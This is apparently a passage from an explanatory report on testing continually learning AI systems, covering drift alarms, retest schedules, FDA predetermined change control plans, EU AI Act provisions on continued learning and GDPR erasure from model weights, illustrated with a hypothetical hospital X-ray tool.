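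Another option is to filter the training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples that produce large gradients do the most damage to safety, and that leaving them out preserves safety without any stored safety data. This may conflict with designs such as Titans and SPRInG, which learn most from text that the model predicts badly. Such text often produces large gradients, so filtering it out may also remove much of what the system was supposed to learn.

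### A running alarm

Scheduled tests leave gaps, and repeating an ordinary statistical test after every batch would eventually cause a false alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for classifiers that update continually. It goes off when

lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on original error + tolerance.

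The lower bound accounts for repeated checking. If the operator accepts a 2.5% chance of error in each bound, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, regardless of the number of checks.

The correct answers are usually unknown during use, so the alarm can estimate errors from the classifier's uncertainty, which is one minus its highest class probability. After each update, the system recalibrates this estimate on stored labeled examples. The guarantee holds only if the estimate keeps separating likely errors from correct answers on the new data.

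Averaging since launch also makes the alarm slow to detect a late failure. Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate for 1,000 batches and then jumps to 60%. If the alarm tolerates a rise of five points, the average takes another 112 batches to cross the 15% limit, and allowing for uncertainty would add to the delay. Restarting the average after each reset or release would help, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

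A chatbot's uncertainty about its next word is a poor indicator of whether its answer is dangerous. An operator could instead have people or a separate model label a random sample of answers as harmful or not. The operator could then use the version of the alarm that uses labels, although errors in the labels would make it less reliable.

### When to test again

The following schedule is a starting point, since the right intervals depend on how quickly a particular system changes:

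| Policy | Before release | During use | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset per sequence | Full safety tests with updates on, including the longest permitted inputs | Daily reset check; full tests for each new base model or update rule | When the maximum length increases |
| Keep for a session | Complete sessions, with tests at the start, middle and end | Monthly tests of full-length sessions | When sessions get longer or people use the system for something new |
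| Carry across sessions | A simulated stream as long as the time between resets, with regular tests along the way | A short test after a fixed number of updates; full tests weekly; a running alarm if labels are available | After a failed short test or a change of subject |
| Keep per user | Adapters trained on varied simulated users | A short test of each new adapter version before it goes live; monthly full tests of a random sample and of the adapters that have drifted most | After a user's complaint or an unusually large update |
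| Pool | Full tests of the first version | Full automated tests of every new version, compared with the previous one and a fixed older one; monthly expert review | When the reward, filter or source of data changes |

Consolidation counts as a new release under any of these policies, because it changes the weights that later sessions start from. Testing a random sample of private adapters isn't enough on its own, because even if 300 adapters all pass, as many as 10,000 in a million could still fail.

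For state that carries across sessions, the simulated stream can help set the interval between short tests. If harmful compliance never rises by more than one percentage point per 1,000 updates and the operator can accept a rise of three points, testing every 1,000 updates leaves some room for error. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, Llama's rate rose from 5.8% to about 30% during the first 936 updates when the first task was coding or summarizing. An operator without good data on the rate of change could begin with a test every 100 updates, and lengthen the interval only after the results have stayed stable through several changes of subject.

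## Meeting legal rules for systems that keep learning

Operators can usually decide how often to retest a changing model, but in some fields they must follow legal requirements. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates significant changes to medical devices. The EU's AI Act has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Neither set of rules covers an ordinary coding assistant, but EU data protection law applies to almost any service that learns from identifiable people's data.

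### Change control plans for medical devices

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new submission to FDA for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for a model that updates every week. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative called the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device, FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission.

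FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three things:

1. A description of the planned changes. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining, evaluating the result and delivering the update, with pass marks set in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, of how the changes affect one another, and of their combined effect.

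The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which helps catch gradual drift. If a change fails its tests because of something in the plan itself, the maker must record the failure and leave the device unchanged.

A plan covers only the changes it describes. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to make it more sensitive and finds that the monitor can now also predict a crisis. The manufacturer can't advertise this new ability without another submission. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes it illegal to sell the device.

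FDA issued the current version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025. Like the earlier version, it is final but nonbinding guidance. The agency also planned to finalize guidance on such plans for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### How the plans relate to lifetime and scope

The guidance asks several questions that overlap with the choices in a policy for adapted state:

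| What FDA asks | Possible answers | Related policy choice |
|---|---|---|
| How does the change happen? | Automatically, by software alone, or manually, with a human step | Whether anyone can review an update before it takes effect |
| Which devices change? | All in the same way (global), or differently for each site or patient (local) | Scope |
| How often do they change? | Anywhere from once a year or less to continuously | Frequency of updates |
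| Can the maker restore an earlier version? | A rollback plan, where applicable | Part of lifetime |

Monthly updates to a pooled model that engineers approve would be global and manual, while an adapter that retrains itself overnight at each hospital would change locally and automatically. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the August 2025 version keeps these distinctions.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. For a small model, the limit could be the certified range of weights that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate. Makers also have to explain which local conditions justify any local changes.

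The length of time a device keeps its updated parameters gets the least attention, and it can't be inferred from how often they are updated. A maker should state it anyway, because it determines whether tests done before release still apply to the device in use.

The rules for medical devices that use generative AI may change, and FDA published a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering controls on later changes that range from internal records to authorization in advance, with change control plans as one option. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Comments closed on October 19. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled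 Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy, so makers must still follow the existing rules.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. Others are part of products that already need a safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I.

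Article 15, as adopted in 2024, is one of two provisions that deal with continued learning. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Luo and colleagues measured the damage from this kind of feedback loop when a model learned from its own text, although their model wasn't a high-risk system.

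Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*). An unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

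This resembles FDA's approach, but the Act doesn't require makers to classify changes as global or local, or to state how often they will occur. FDA also reviews every plan itself, whereas the providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessments.

Neither provision applies yet. An amending regulation postponed the rules in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

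| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | August 2, 2028 |

The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for how much to reduce a feedback loop. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

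Makers of medical devices have another reason to check the current text. The 2024 Act listed medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B, where most of the Act, including Articles 15 and 43, does not apply directly. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the 2026 amendments in the full text and is a convenient place to start. The example below assumes medical devices are in Section A.

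### A diagnostic tool that adapts at each hospital

Suppose a company sells a tool that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays. The base weights are the same everywhere, but each hospital has an adapter that retrains every week on that hospital's confirmed diagnoses.

The X-ray company would describe these to FDA as local, automatic, weekly changes. It would explain that hospitals have different scanners and patients, limit retraining to the adapter, and set a pass mark, such as a sensitivity (the share of real cases that the tool flags) no more than two percentage points below the original 90%. In an encouraging FDA example, a maker retrains ventilator software to suit particular sites. The maker needs no new submission because its plan covers the change and it follows the plan, but it does need one when it has to use a different standard for deciding the correct answers. The X-ray company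 could have the same problem if its plan calls for two radiologists to confirm each case and a small hospital has only one.

Small hospitals would also struggle to test the weekly updates. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 860 confirmed cases. A hospital with ten a week would need about 20 months to collect them. With 50 cases, the margin is about eight points, so a local test could catch only a large failure. The company could add a large test set from many hospitals, but this would show only whether the adapter still works in general, not whether it suits its own hospital. The guidance also recommends test data from sites other than those that supplied the training data, which makes sense for a global model but not for one meant to fit a single site. The company should therefore discuss its test plan with FDA before applying.

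The AI Act would require the company to describe the same updates in its technical documentation and to deal with a feedback loop. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and the tool flags 80 of them. Doctors order further scans for flagged patients and confirm all 80 cases, but find only five of the 20 that the tool missed. The hospital's records now show 85 cases, so the tool's sensitivity appears to be 94% (80 out of 85) when it is really 80%. The next update also trains the tool on 15 X-rays of pneumonia labeled as healthy, which may make it more likely to miss similar cases. To limit this, the hospital could have radiologists independently read a random sample of the X-rays that the tool didn't flag.

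The two regimes would treat later events as follows:

| Event | FDA | AI Act, once the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| An update follows the plan and passes its tests | No new submission; the maker documents the change and informs users | No new assessment |
| An update fails its tests | The maker records the failure and doesn't release it | If released anyway, it needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
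| The company trains the tool to detect collapsed lungs too | New submission | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| The company merges the hospitals' adapters into one shared model | New submission, unless the plan includes the merge | New assessment if the merge was unplanned and affects compliance |

The merge turns a local change into a global one, and the evidence from separate hospitals doesn't show that the combined model is safe. This step is easy to overlook because it uses only adapters that have already passed their tests. A hospital that makes a substantial modification itself can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act.

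### Erasing a person's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when they withdraw the consent the operator relied on. The operator normally has a month to respond. Exceptions include medical records that a hospital is legally required to keep.

If each user has a separate adapter, the operator can delete it along with its optimizer values and any older versions, but also has to deal with the transcripts and any practice material made from them. An adapter trained on one person's conversations and stored under that person's account is best treated as personal data, even though nobody can read it. If the operator has already consolidated the adapter into shared weights, deleting the adapter removes only part of the person's influence.

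Erasing one person's data from pooled weights is much harder because later updates depend on earlier ones. Suppose a shared weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway toward a value suggested by one user's data. Anna's value is 1, so the weight moves to 0.5. Ben's value is 0, so it moves to 0.25. If Anna asks for erasure and the operator subtracts her recorded step of 0.5, the weight becomes −0.25. Without Anna's data, it would have stayed at 0. The reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before Anna's data and repeat the training without it. At one update every five hours, removing data from six months ago would mean repeating about 880 updates. Some of the feedback used in those updates would also have come from users responding to a model that Anna's data had influenced.

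European regulators have taken different positions on whether the right to erasure reaches the weights at all:

- Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data. In its view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.
- The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case, and they can order the deletion of a model that somebody developed unlawfully.
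- France's authority, the CNIL, recommends retraining a model that contains personal data when this is proportionate. Otherwise, it accepts measures such as filters that stop the model from revealing the data.

The Board's test is safer to plan for. An operator can't pass it just by asking the model for a user's secret and getting no answer, because Song and colleagues found that an update can make a secret more likely without making it the model's first choice. However, not every trace of a person's data is personal data. If Anna's conversations slightly changed how the model answers cooking questions, that change may reveal nothing about her.

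An operator can avoid much of the problem by keeping personal details in private text or adapters and filtering them out before pooling. It can also retrain the shared model regularly from a fixed checkpoint, leaving out the data of anyone who has asked for erasure since the previous retraining.

In the hospital example, each adapter is private to one hospital but pooled across its patients. If a patient successfully asks for an X-ray to be removed from the training data, the company would have to retrain the adapter without it, which is practical for a small adapter. In the United States, the retrained adapter would be a new version that has to pass the tests in the change control plan. A company that sells the tool in both markets should therefore include retraining after an erasure among its planned changes.

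### Changes that last only seconds

None of these rules specifies how to treat fast weights that a system resets after each input. FDA's guidance mentions devices that adapt continuously to new data during use, but not devices that then erase the change. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Read literally, that includes a test-time training layer that changes its weights while processing a single X-ray.

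Such a layer is probably better read as part of a fixed device. If the update rule never changes and the reset is complete, the same X-ray gives the same result this year and next, apart from rounding. Tests before release then cover the device that patients encounter, provided updates were switched on during the tests. Someone could object that the law refers to learning without setting a minimum duration, so even brief learning counts, and neither text rules out that reading.

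The argument is weaker if one patient's data can affect another's result, even briefly. For example, a classifier that recomputes its normalization values from each batch keeps nothing afterward, but its answer for one patient depends on which other patients' X-rays are in the batch. The maker could process each patient separately, or test the classifier on many combinations of patients.

According to Arnold & Porter, FDA's 2026 discussion paper covers questions about conversational systems that become more directive over several turns, such as a health chatbot that moves from giving general information to telling a patient what to do. This can happen with frozen weights because the conversation is in the context. A regulator concerned about such changes might therefore pay more attention to how much behavior can shift within a session than to whether the weights changed.

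Data protection law has no exemption for short storage, and using personal data for two seconds still counts as processing. But by the time an erasure request arrives, the fast weights are gone, and only logs or saved copies are left to delete.

Until regulators address the question, a maker can reduce the risk by describing the temporary updates and the reset in its application and technical documentation. The maker should also include tests showing that one patient's data doesn't affect the next patient's result, and treat any failed reset as a device fault.
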